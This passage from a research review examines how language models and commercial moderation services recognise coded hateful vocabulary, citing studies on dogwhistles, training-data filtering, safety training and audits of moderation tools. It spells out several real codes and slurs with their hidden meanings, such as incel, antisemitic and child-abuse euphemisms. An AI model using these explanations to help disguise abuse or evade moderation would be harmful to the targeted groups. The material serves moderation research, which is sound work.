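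Part of this gap arises because a coded post contained about two coded expressions on average, and a model could label the post correctly after finding just one. A model can also flag a post without identifying which words are coded. When its prompt included the classes, GPT-5.4 flagged 95% of the posts containing ciphers or number codes but located only 45% of the codes. A moderator who received such a flag would know that something was hidden but might look at the wrong words.

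A model can also locate a code without understanding it. Firoozfar and colleagues asked for the meaning of each expression in their prompt but scored only the labels and locations. A model that copied out "88" and explained it as somebody's year of birth would have received full marks.

The breakdown by class shows where GPT-5.4 went wrong. These are the six classes most relevant to hateful vocabulary for which there were at least 50 expressions:

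| Class | Expressions | Located | Located, with the 11 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respelling | 228 | 75% | 90% |
| Phonetic substitution | 365 | 59% | 69% |
| Acronyms and shortened words | 382 | 45% | 62% |
| Ordinary words, numbers and symbols with a second meaning | 194 | 40% | 57% |
| Words built from parts | 68 | 31% | 53% |
| Ciphers and number codes | 138 | 27% | 45% |

GPT-5.4 did best when the disguised word still looked or sounded like the original. It did much worse with acronyms and second meanings, which require knowing the convention, and this fits the trouble Llama had with Stormfront. The low score for words built from parts is more surprising, given how easily models spot "-cel" words. However, there were only 68 words built from parts, and incels constantly reuse the same few pieces, whereas a one-off blend on TikTok may contain nothing familiar. GPT-5.4 also had difficulty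 with expressions that combined several mechanisms, locating 101 of the 257 without the classes and 147 with them.

Adding the classes to the prompt increased the share of uncoded posts wrongly flagged, from 7% to 10% for GPT-5.4 and from 9% to 14% for Sonnet. Two of the four earlier schemes lowered GPT-5.4's scores, so an incomplete scheme could be worse than none. Removing any one of the 11 classes from the prompt reduced accuracy by 2% to 4%. The models may have treated the list as complete and missed codes that didn't fit it.

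These models are much better than Llama 3.3, but they still missed many codes. The tests differ in almost every respect, so the misses don't show that the models are worse at extremist vocabulary than the earlier results suggest. Many of the codes on TikTok and Bluesky concern sex, drugs or self-harm. The models also had to find the codes unprompted, whereas Llama was told that every word it had to define was in-group language. The results may also understate what current models can do, because the developers have since released stronger ones.

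### Coded restaurant reviews

Chinese-language reviews can test whether models recognise coded language without using hateful content. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, collected 7,744 Chinese reviews from Google Maps, 900 of them coded. The title comes from a customer who wanted to warn other Chinese speakers without the restaurant noticing. The Chinese for "not tasty", *bu hao chi*, sounds like *bao chi* when spoken quickly, which translates literally as "newspaper eat".

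DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest F1 score for detecting coded reviews (0.78), followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.77) and GPT-5-mini (0.74). Two much smaller models scored 0.56 and 0.46.

To test whether the models could use the hidden meaning, Wan and colleagues also asked them to predict each reviewer's star rating. GPT-5-mini's average squared error was 0.52 on ordinary reviews and 0.68 on coded ones. The error on coded reviews fell to 0.55 when the researchers replaced the codes with their meanings, so most of the extra error apparently came from the codes. The replacement made no real difference for DeepSeek-V3.2, the model that was best at detecting the codes (0.80 before and 0.82 after), perhaps because something else about these reviews made them hard to rate.

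Firoozfar and colleagues also tested their three newer models on coded Chinese reviews, with far worse results. Without the 11 classes, Sonnet 4.6 detected 54% of them, GPT-5.4 17% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 12%. The models can probably read Chinese puns, and the low scores may reflect a narrow definition of "coded" as much as any lack of knowledge. The instructions for the English posts were to count a code only if its hidden meaning was sensitive or likely to attract moderation. If the Chinese test used the same rule, the models had good reason to ignore many of the codes. The most common one in Wan and colleagues' reviews, for example, is just a cute way of writing the word for "of".

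### Difficult messages on Discord

A model that detects a code may still misread the message. In *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026) tested interpretation using chats about cybercrime from the messaging platform Discord. From 1.3 million messages, one of the researchers picked 100 that looked difficult because of slang, codes, abbreviations or local references. In 73 of them, at least one term had a relevant meaning that Wiktionary didn't list.

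The researchers asked two of OpenAI's open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B, to explain each message, first alone and then with the 20 messages before it and the 20 after. Three graduate students, trained in language processing but outsiders to these communities, did the same. They then tried again with the whole channel history, web searches, dictionaries and help from a language model. Three other students compared every answer with a reference interpretation and decided whether it matched, partly matched or missed the meaning.

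| Full matches out of 100 | Message alone | With 40 surrounding messages | With the whole channel and outside sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (average of three) | 2.7 | 5.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33 | 41 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37 | 58 | – |

With the surrounding messages, GPT-OSS-120B also had 23 partial matches, and it missed the meaning of the other 19.

The two models scored almost the same when given only the message, but adding the conversation gained the larger model 21 matches and the smaller one only 8. The larger model may have known few extra terms but made better use of the clues around them. With only 100 messages and one answer to each, some of the difference could be luck.

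The models' lead over the students is less impressive than it looks. The students wrote their interpretations of the English slang in Japanese. A researcher also chose messages that looked hard for a person, which would lower the students' scores more than those of a model that has difficulty with different messages. An experienced moderator who knew the slang would presumably have done much better. Still, the comparison shows that a model can be more useful than an educated outsider reading the same 41 messages.

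The 62.7 should be read with even more caution, because the same three students wrote the reference interpretations. They discussed their final answers until they agreed, and an information security expert then reviewed the result. This clearly favoured their own answers. They could also consult a language model, which may have made the references more like a model's interpretations. Still, the rise from 5.3 to 62.7 is too large to dismiss. The students could understand most of these messages once they were able to look things up, which the two models could not do.

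The researchers chose difficult messages, so these scores don't estimate how often models misread ordinary Discord chat. The scores may also understate what current models can do. Okatsu and colleagues used open-weight models, which they could run on their own computers to keep sensitive messages away from outside companies, and they did not try to find the best prompt. On the other hand, the messages dated from October 2023, so much of the slang had time to spread before the models were trained, and newer slang could be harder for them.

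The most worrying errors came from coded terms that also made sense literally. In one message, "cheese pizza" meant child sexual abuse material, but the model read it as a question about a video of a pizza. The model also misread local abbreviations. When someone asked how much "djs" was left, for example, the model took the question to be about discounts. The writer meant David Jones, a department store chain in Australia. Disguised spellings such as "m3th0d" were easier, as they were for GPT-5.4.

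The students had a similar problem with a message that read "Lemme google rw". They could tell that the writer was about to search for something called "rw", but they couldn't find out what it was from the rest of the channel or the web.

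## Why models lack some of this vocabulary

A language model can't define a term that never appeared in its training text, and it may fail on one that appeared only a few times. It is hard to work out why a model lacks a particular word. Meta filtered harmful content out of the training data for its Llama 3 models but has not published its exact criteria, as Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Llama 3.3 misread "roping" because a filter had removed incel threads, because the word was too rare, or because its other meanings were more common. Most of the evidence about why models lack words comes from smaller models that researchers trained themselves.

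### How filters remove pages

The simplest filter is a word list. C4, a 2019 snapshot of the web that many models have trained on, originally left out every page containing any entry on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Such a filter ignores context, so it removes both a hateful thread and an article explaining a slur.

A toxicity classifier assesses a text as a whole. Google's Perspective API, for example, was trained on online comments that people had rated, and gives each text a score from 0 to 1. The developer chooses a threshold and discards every text that scores above it. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and papers and found eight kinds of harm filter, so two developers who both report removing toxic text may have removed quite different pages.

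Both kinds of filter can remove a coded term without recognising it. A filter can remove a thread that would have taught a model what "roping" means because someone in it used a listed swear word. A post with no offensive words is more likely to be kept, but it may explain less.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters, two word lists and two classifiers, on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, a list of sexual terms caught 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs caught only 3.5% and 5.7% respectively, because it contained little vocabulary about transgender people. None of the four filters flagged 2,948 sentences that a separate safety model labelled toxic or demeaning.

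Two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the filtered sentences they reviewed, including a film critic's line about a lesbian character and a drag queen. That figure may not hold for ordinary web pages, since the researchers chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them. But the filters do remove some text from which a model could learn how people use a slur without contempt.

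### What filtering does to recognition

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured the effect by training 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and tested how well it distinguished toxic posts from harmless ones. They also measured how often the models, before fine-tuning, continued a prompt with text that Perspective scored as toxic. These are the results for C4, relative to a model trained on all of it:

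| Training text | Share of C4 kept | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the least toxic pages | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Without pages scoring above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Without pages containing a listed word | 79% | −1.8% | −25.6% |
| Without pages scoring above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Without pages scoring above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

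Filtering made the models less toxic but worse at identifying toxicity. The word list seems worse than the classifier at a threshold of 0.5, which harmed identification equally and reduced toxic generation more. This comparison slightly favours the classifier, Perspective, because it also scored the generated text.

Having less training text can't fully explain the model's worse results under the strictest filter, which discarded 39% of the corpus. When Longpre and colleagues kept only pages resembling Wikipedia, books and selected websites, they discarded 54% of C4, yet identification improved by 1.8%. The model trained without the least toxic pages also beat the unfiltered one on all four tests, despite having less text.

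The damage varied considerably between tests. On the hardest, a collection of posts meant to fool classifiers, the strictest filter lowered the score from 84.2 to 75.6, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On ToxiGen, which contains subtle and implied hostility towards minorities, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Each setting had only one model, so the smaller differences could be luck. Every model was also trained on labelled examples before its test, which may have repaired some of the damage.

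Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They trained several versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus enough 4chan posts to make up between 0% and 25% of the total, and trained each version twice. The more 4chan text the training data contained, the better the model identified toxicity in the ToxiGen dataset, and its general ability hardly changed.

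The researchers also tested whether the models represented toxicity differently internally. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from a model's internal activity. They trained one probe on each model's 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher for the model trained on 25% 4chan text than for the one trained on none, but more of its probes were highly accurate.

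4chan differs from C4 in style as well as toxicity, so the improvement might have come from training on informal chat. To test this, Wang and colleagues took a version of OLMo 1B that had almost finished training and replaced about 5% of its last four billion tokens with Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. The original model, trained without those documents, was the worst at recognising toxic comments. Adding only the harmless sentences from the documents didn't help. The toxic sentences, rather than the informal style, seem to have improved recognition.

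None of these experiments asked a model to define a word. A model could pass their tests by detecting insults and hostility without being able to define "roping". The experiments show that filtering weakens a related skill, and its effect on coded vocabulary is inferred from that result.

Filtering can remove a model's knowledge of a subject if the developer is thorough. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from training text, token by token. On medical text, their largest filtered models performed like unfiltered models trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, so experiments on small models may understate what filtering does to large ones. But Rathi and Radford were trying to remove an entire subject, while the filters that Stranisci and colleagues tested let through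 a lot of hateful text.

### Rare words and new ones

Even without a filter, a forum makes up very little of a modern training set. De Kock and colleagues collected every public post on their incel forum up to November 2024, about 10.3 million posts with a median length of 44 characters. At roughly four characters per token, that suggests over 100 million tokens. The true total is probably higher, because a few long posts can add a lot without changing the median, but it is unlikely to exceed a billion. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens. If it had included the whole forum, the posts would have made up less than one part in 15,000 of the data, and a word that only a few members used would have been very rare.

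Kolla, Ilievski and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Slang Representation Methods*, found that a few examples of a slang word were not enough for BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to learn it. They trained BERT from scratch on Urban Dictionary's usage examples, in which each slang word appeared at most three or four times. To fill the blank in "This place is amazing. It is ___", this model predicted a full stop, while a version trained on 873 million tweets predicted "awesome". The tweet-trained version also detected hate speech better than standard BERT, which was trained mainly on Wikipedia and books (F1 of 0.80 against 0.74). Some of that advantage must come from familiarity with tweets in general, since the test consisted of tweets.

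Rare words are also at a disadvantage because models often split them into fragments. BERT, for instance, split "lol" into "lo" and "l". Kolla and colleagues added slang words to the tweet model's vocabulary to keep each one whole, but the model's scores did not improve. This suggests that the main problem was a shortage of examples, since a model still needs examples to learn what a newly added word means.

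Li and colleagues offer a possible explanation of what happens inside the model. A model can represent a feature of text as a direction in its internal space. If there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap. They measure the *entanglement* of feature $i$ as

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means the feature shares its direction with no other, and 1 means that another feature lies along exactly the same line. The researchers trained a tiny model that had only four dimensions for 12 features, and gave it less data about some of them. Those features were more entangled than the rest, and became less so as the researchers added data. If large models behave similarly, they may blur a rare slang sense into something more common. But this is a big step from a toy model trained on artificial sequences,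 and nobody ran the test on slang.

Training text also goes out of date. Longpre and colleagues trained models on web snapshots from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then tested them on news, tweets and scientific papers from different years. The 1.5-billion-parameter models' scores fell by about 0.4 points on average for each year between the snapshot and the test, even after fine-tuning on examples from the same period as the test. The drop was steeper when the test was newer than the snapshot.

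The average loss of 0.4 points understates the problem for new words, because most words in a news article mean what they meant a year earlier. A model can fail completely on a newly coined word. If its training data ended in June 2022, it could not have seen the "-cel" word that incels made from Highland Park after the shooting there that July. It might recognise the town and the ending, but it could not know about the shooting.

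It is still unclear how much recency contributes to the errors on extremist vocabulary. De Kock and colleagues used posts from 2018 to 2024 but did not analyse the effect of time, so their results don't show whether Llama did worse on newer words. Mendelsohn and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 did badly on transphobic dogwhistles partly because many are fairly new. They also suggest that GPT-3 was trained on less text from transphobic communities, and that people often put these codes in screen names and profiles instead of posts, either of which would also produce a low score.

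### Learning a code from insiders or from critics

A model can come across a dogwhistle on a white-supremacist forum, where people use the term without explaining it, or in an article about white supremacists, where a journalist quotes the term and says what it means. Mendelsohn and colleagues think GPT-3 may have learned dogwhistles from either source, but their experiment could not distinguish between the two.

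An article about a coded term can teach a model to recite the definition without showing it many real uses. Such a model might correctly explain what "cosmopolitan" secretly means when asked, yet miss the coded use in a post. A model that has read only forum posts may have seen how people use the term without an explanation of what it means. Articles also appear late, since a journalist has to notice a code before explaining it.

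GPT-3 did much better on politicians' formal dogwhistles than on online ones. This may be because it learned dogwhistles from critics, who write a lot about politicians' language, or simply because phrases such as "inner city" appear far more often than coded terms from 4chan.

Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled their glossary from academic papers, news coverage, blogs and wikis, so someone had already exposed every term in it. GPT-3's scores therefore don't measure how well it knows codes that outsiders have yet to notice, which a model could only learn from insiders. The researchers propose training models on text that includes uses of a dogwhistle but none of the articles exposing it, which would show whether a model can learn the meaning from use alone.

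A single published explanation is also not always enough for a model to learn a term. De Kock and colleagues cite a Wiktionary entry for "go ER" and a page about "KLASP" from the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, but Llama 3.3 got both terms wrong. Meta may have left those pages out of the training data, or they may have appeared there too few times for Llama to learn the terms.

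### Common meanings crowd out rare ones

Models may miss a word's slang meaning when another meaning is more common. "Fob" can be a derogatory word for an immigrant, but most people use it for a key ring attachment. "Soy" is a bean, but on many forums it is also an insult for men who seem unmanly. De Kock and colleagues did not count how many of Llama's wrong definitions involved such words, so the size of the problem is unknown. Kolla and colleagues saw the same difficulty in older models with "sick", which can mean ill or excellent.

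A little arithmetic shows why the ordinary meaning is so hard to dislodge. Suppose that one in every 1,000 uses of "fob" is the insult, and that a post contains wording 50 times as likely to accompany the insult as the key ring. The odds of the insult are then

$$\frac{1}{999}\times 50\approx 0.05$$

or about 1 in 20. The key ring remains the better guess despite what looks like strong evidence. If the post comes from a forum where half the uses are insults, the same wording makes the insult about 98% likely. A model that doesn't know where a post came from may therefore choose the wrong sense for perfectly good reasons.

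A model that misses a term's rare meaning has a knowledge gap only if it never learned that meaning. When the word "secretly" in a prompt got GPT-3 to give a covert meaning, the model had usually learned that meaning but defaulted to the common one. Defaulting to the common meaning would be a reasoning failure if the post contained enough clues to the covert one. A single wrong definition of "fob" could come from either problem.

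### What safety training changes

After the main training, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026) found no sign that ordinary instruction training makes models less able to recognise abuse. They used probes to predict the toxicity score Perspective would give a prompt, and examined more than 20 models from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families. In six models that had not yet had instruction training, the predictions correlated with the actual scores at up to 0.83. Information about toxicity was strongest in the first third of the layers.

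Instruction training strengthened information about the prompt's toxicity and made the models' own writing less toxic. The researchers generated 25 continuations of each prompt and recorded the most toxic one. For toxic prompts, the average toxicity score of that continuation fell from 0.62 to 0.33 after instruction training. Models that carried more information about a toxic prompt into their answers tended to produce less toxic text (correlation −0.89).

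To test whether the information was responsible, Waldis and colleagues made OLMo skip layers that strongly represent toxicity, one at a time. Its output usually became more toxic, by 2.0 points on average and 6.2 for the worst layer. This supports a causal link, but not very strongly, because skipping a layer also removes whatever else that layer does.

They found a different pattern with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Using DPO to make a model less toxic removed a substantial amount of information from the model's internal activity, particularly in the upper layers. The loss extended beyond information about toxicity, and even the length of the prompt became harder to read from that activity. This kind of detoxification may therefore damage a moderation model in ways that a toxicity test would miss.

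The study also complicates the case against filtering, because filtering evidently does not leave a model unable to represent abuse. OLMo represented toxicity strongly even though its developers had filtered its training text for toxicity. But the probes measured sensitivity to toxic text in general, and they detected profanity more easily than threats, which depend more on context. The incel post about "mentalcels going ER" has no swear words, so it is probably closer to the kind of toxic text that models represent less well.

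### When a model refuses to answer

Safety training can also hide what a model has learned. When Llama refused to define terms it labeled hate speech, a grader looking for definitions would have found none, just as if the terms had been missing from the model's training data. Llama had probably learned at least that the terms were offensive, though perhaps not exactly what they meant.

Asking again usually helps to show whether a model hasn't learned a word or is refusing to explain it. An evaluator can explain that the question is for research, or offer several definitions and ask which is right. If the model then answers correctly, it had already learned the word. Evaluators should also count refusals separately from wrong definitions, because more training on forum text won't fix refusals.

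Refusals can't account for much of Llama's trouble with this vocabulary. It refused only a few times, and when it translated "roping" as "forming romantic relationships", it was getting the meaning wrong rather than withholding it.

### Should developers keep toxic text out?

According to De Kock and colleagues, developers don't want a model to produce toxic language, but a model that has read too little of it may be poor at recognising it.

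The best argument for filtering is that later training doesn't reliably undo what a model has learned. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reported that further training on cleaner text made models less likely to produce toxic language spontaneously, but certain prompts could still elicit it. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found that, in very small models, dropping the 3.4% of training sentences that were toxic reduced bias significantly and performance slightly. Dropping the same number of harmless sentences reduced performance as much but bias less. The performance loss therefore seems to have come from having less text, and the reduction in bias from removing the toxic sentences. Rathi and Radford also found that developers could still align a model's behaviour in a subject they had filtered out, so a model may not need detailed knowledge of a subject to behave well when it comes up.

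Li and colleagues argue that training a model on some toxic text makes it easier to control. Before any correction, their model trained on 10% 4chan text scored 49.5 out of 100 for toxicity in its responses to ToxiGen prompts, compared with 41.4 for the clean model. After DPO, it scored 27.5 and the clean model 38.9. Gently adjusting the models' internal activity as they generated text brought the scores down to 16.3 and 36.3. Stronger adjustment reduced toxicity further but made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The benefit of adding 4chan text shrank once its share went above 10%. The models had one billion parameters, so the best share for a large model could be quite different.

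The case for including toxic text in training data is stronger for a model that only moderates. It returns a label or a score, so its ability to write abuse matters much less than its ability to recognize it. Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers who care most about identifying toxicity remove the least toxic pages, and de Kock and colleagues suggest separate models for writing and monitoring. But many platforms moderate with general-purpose models, whose developers also have to worry about what the models write for other users.

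Wang and colleagues tried to get round the conflict by changing what the model learns from each word. Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting every token, including a slur. In their simplest method, the model reads the toxic tokens but earns no reward for predicting them. It minimises

$$-\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{low-risk}}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_i$ is a token and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. If someone posts a slur and another user replies "you'll get banned for that", the model practises predicting the reply, which requires some understanding of the slur, but never practises writing the slur itself. In tests on OLMo 1B, this produced a model that recognised toxicity better than one trained normally on the same Reddit documents and generated significantly less of it.

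The method depends on a classifier to mark the toxic tokens in advance. That should work for familiar slurs, but a classifier that doesn't know the incel meaning of "roping" would leave it unmarked. The model would then learn to write the word as readily as any other, though it could still learn what it means.

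## Hateful posts that pass because a term is not understood

Suppose someone posts "Cosmopolitans are greedy liars" and means Jews. A model that misses the antisemitic sense interprets this as an insult to well-travelled people, who aren't a protected group under Meta's hate policy, so it labels the post "allowed". Its only error is misinterpreting "cosmopolitans", since it applies the policy correctly to that interpretation.

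A word the model has never seen may do less damage than one it takes literally. A model that doesn't know "foid" could still send "Foids are greedy liars" to a moderator, because the post obviously insults some group of people. It would have no such reason to flag a post that uses "cosmopolitans" as a code word for Jews if it took the word literally.

How much an unknown term matters also depends on the rule. If the post had called for killing cosmopolitans, the model could have applied a rule against threats without knowing whom the word meant. Hate speech rules are more likely to fail because they usually require the model to identify the target. Other codes, such as "roping" for suicide, hide the act instead, and a model that doesn't know them will miss violations of a self-harm rule.

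A system can also interpret a post correctly and still pass it. The post's score may fall just short of the operator's threshold, or the policy may not cover the target, as with an incel's rant against "normies". Platforms have loosened their content rules since 2024, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) note in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, so some posts that would once have counted as misses may now be allowed. A researcher has to rule out these explanations before attributing a miss to vocabulary.

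### Changing one term in a hateful sentence

In 2023 Mendelsohn and colleagues tested whether Google's Perspective API scores a hateful sentence differently when only the name of the target group changes. They took 237 hateful templates from HateCheck, a collection of test sentences for hate speech detectors, and filled the blank in each with an ordinary group name such as "Jewish people", a slur, or a dogwhistle. The terms referred mostly to Black, Jewish and transgender people. The API scored the resulting 7,665 sentences for toxicity, severe toxicity and attacks on identity.

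Sentences with dogwhistles had lower average scores on all three measures than sentences with group names or slurs. The same was true for racist, antisemitic and transphobic terms taken separately. The rest of each sentence stayed the same, so the term must have caused the difference.

It is less clear why the term mattered. Perspective estimates how likely a reader is to see a comment as toxic, and most readers would think "cosmopolitan" harmless. A low score could therefore accurately predict how readers would react, but it would do little to help a moderator find antisemitism.

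Perspective also tended to score group names as toxic in themselves. In early tests by Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, even "I am a gay man" got a high score. Replacing a group name with almost anything else might therefore have lowered the score. Mendelsohn and colleagues could have checked this by filling the same blanks with "accountants", but they compared only group names, slurs and dogwhistles. They also reported average scores without choosing a threshold, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the sentences a platform would have passed.

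On average, Perspective gave sentences with slurs lower toxicity scores than the same sentences with plain group names, and the gap was largest for antisemitic slurs. The best-known slur for Black people almost always scored higher than "Black", but a highly derogatory word for Jews was among the slurs that scored lower than the plain name. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective may not have recognised some slurs as references to a group, just as it missed the dogwhistles. They did not test this, and inflated scores for the plain names could explain part of the gap. But the differences between slurs suggest that Perspective's familiarity with a slur affected the score. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that also suggests this, in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

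### The end of Perspective API

These results are now mainly historical, and a dogwhistle that got a low score in 2023 might get a different one today. Jigsaw retrained Perspective several times without publishing version numbers, and Perspective's scores changed a good deal. When researchers rescored the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%.

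Nobody will be able to test Perspective on new sentences once Jigsaw closes it after 31 December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service is closing because there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw won't help users move to another one. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but these don't cover dogwhistles that are missing from those texts.

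Llama Guard, from Meta, and ShieldGemma, from Google, are language models prompted with the operator's own policy. Two platforms with different policies can therefore run the same model on the same post and get different answers, even when the model interprets every term correctly.

### Five commercial services

Many websites buy moderation from large technology companies. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited Perspective and four other services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024, using posts from four existing datasets. Civil Comments (longer comments) and HateXplain (shorter posts) contain mostly explicit hate. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, and a language model wrote much of ToxiGen.

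In this table, the first figure is the share of hateful posts that the service missed and the second is the share of harmless posts that it flagged:

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% | 25% / 13% | 52% / 7% |
| Google Natural Language | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% | 22% / 50% | 36% / 39% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% | 42% / 32% | 64% / 16% |
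| OpenAI Moderation | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% | 53% / 9% | 33% / 6% |
| Perspective API | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% | 55% / 22% | 75% / 1% |

The 33% miss rate for OpenAI's service on ToxiGen looks wrong. The audit gives the service's accuracy on ToxiGen as 70.3%. Half the posts were hateful, so if the service wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones, it must have missed about 54% of the hateful ones to have that accuracy.

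All five services missed a larger share of the hate in the two implicit datasets than in either explicit one. But implicit hate often contains no coded terms. One ToxiGen sentence claims that people's worth depends on how much melanin is in their skin. A system could interpret every word correctly and still fail to classify the sentence as racist.

How much hate a system missed also depended on its threshold, the score a post needs to be flagged. The audit also reports AUC, a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On ToxiGen, Perspective had an AUC of 82.9% and Amazon 79.2%, so Perspective was slightly better at ranking the posts. But Perspective missed 75% of the hateful posts, while Amazon missed 52%, because so few posts reached Perspective's threshold. Perspective flagged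 only 1% of the harmless posts, so an operator could have lowered the threshold to catch more hate, though it would also have flagged some more harmless posts.

The worst-served group varied with the service. Hartmann and colleagues single out LGBTQ people in their summary of missed implicit hate, but elsewhere they say that abuse of disabled, Asian and Latino people most often went undetected. They also calculated a version of AUC for each group, using an equal mix of posts about that group and posts from the whole dataset. On ToxiGen, Microsoft's service scored 49% for LGBTQ people, about the same as guessing. Google's scored 49% for Jewish people and 41% for disabled people. OpenAI's did best on disabled people, at 93%, and worst on women, at 82%, while the other four did best on women. A platform would need to check the results for its own supplier, since an average across the five would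 hide most of these differences.

### Why the services missed these posts

To find out what caused the errors, Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP, a method that hides different combinations of words from a classifier and measures how much each word raises or lowers the score. Two of them then read a sample of 1,086 missed posts from ToxiGen and HateXplain, along with the SHAP results, and assigned each post a likely cause.

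The category closest to a vocabulary problem is "paraphrased target", where the service apparently failed to recognise a name for a group. These names include some slurs as well as newer coinages. The category accounted for 15% of Amazon's misses, 12% of OpenAI's and 8% or 9% for each of the other three services, or about 11% of the whole sample. Implicit hate was more common, at 19% to 28%. Some of the implicitly hateful posts may also have contained coded terms, so the share of misses involving vocabulary could be higher than 11%.

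In a further 7% to 12% of the misses, the researchers disagreed with the dataset and thought the post wasn't hateful. They were unsure about another 12% to 18%. When they classified the same posts separately, their agreement was a kappa of 0.59, so even the clearer cases involved a fair amount of judgement.

This is better evidence about vocabulary than the miss rates alone, but the cause of the misses is still inferred. SHAP can show that a slur had little effect on the score, but not whether the service had never learned the slur or had learned it and given it too little weight. These services return only scores, so nobody can check by prompting them for a definition.

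Friendly words caused some of the other misses. "Lucky", "health" and "brave" were among those that did most to make the services pass hateful posts. Such words can also mislead a detector that understands the code. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, a 2026 paper on implicit hate, describes a system that correctly connected picking cotton with slavery but then passed a post that mocked the persecution of a minority, apparently because the post contained cheerful words such as "enjoy".

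The audit covered only English, and the services have had more than two years to change. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) still describes implicit and context-dependent hate as the main difficulty. It also points to persistent failures on slang in Southeast Asian languages with little training data.

### The same services flagged harmless posts about the same groups

Hartmann and colleagues found that the services relied heavily on the names of groups to recognise hate. This made them likely to miss hateful posts that didn't name their target and to flag harmless posts that named a group. Google's service was the most extreme, flagging 385 of the 400 posts about Jewish people in ToxiGen, half of which were harmless.

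The researchers measured the effect of a group's name alone by swapping terms for minorities with terms for the corresponding majority, as in "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great". They used 34 pairs of terms in 25,738 pairs of artificial sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts. Most minority terms raised the scores, and the effect was generally larger in harmless sentences. "Gay" raised them by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". OpenAI's service showed the least bias and Amazon's the most, mainly against Muslims and Jews.

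Terms for Latino people, by contrast, usually produced lower scores than terms for white people. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few hateful examples about Latino and Asian people, which would also explain why the services missed so much of the abuse aimed at them. This would not necessarily be a gap in vocabulary, since the services presumably recognized the word "Latino".

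The researchers also classified 928 false alarms. The main categories were:

| Harmless content that the service flagged | Share of false alarms, by service |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of hateful events or topics | 9% to 35% |
| Neutral mentions of a group | 6% to 27% |
| Slurs or swearing used without hate | 5% to 23% for slurs, 2% to 6% for swearing |
| Counterspeech | 6% to 9% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 0% to 10% |
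| Dialects such as African American English | 1% to 7% |

Again, some of the errors may have been in the datasets. The researchers considered between 2% and 13% of these supposedly harmless posts hateful.

### What gets through on Roblox

Unlike benchmarks, recordings of live game chat show what other players see. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) recorded the public chat in four popular games on Roblox, a platform used by many children. Their 336 hours of recordings, from 2024 and 2025, contain about two million messages from 105,214 players. Roblox replaces words that break its rules with hash signs before other players see them. It did this in 88,273 messages, or about 4%, and let the rest through unchanged.

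The researchers divided the chat into blocks of 50 messages and used GPT-OSS-120B to find blocks that looked unsafe. They read 440 of these blocks and confirmed that 322 contained harmful material, including harassment, threats, grooming and racist abuse. Of the 40 they read for hate speech, they confirmed 29.

Some of this abuse was coded. In one exchange, a player made remarks about Black people and then used "monkey" as an insult. Roblox hid some of the surrounding words but left "monkey" visible, and another player replied that the remark was racist. Abbreviated swear words also got through. Many of the other conversations contained no obscure terms. Requests to continue a chat on another app, for example, used ordinary language and looked suspicious only within a longer exchange.

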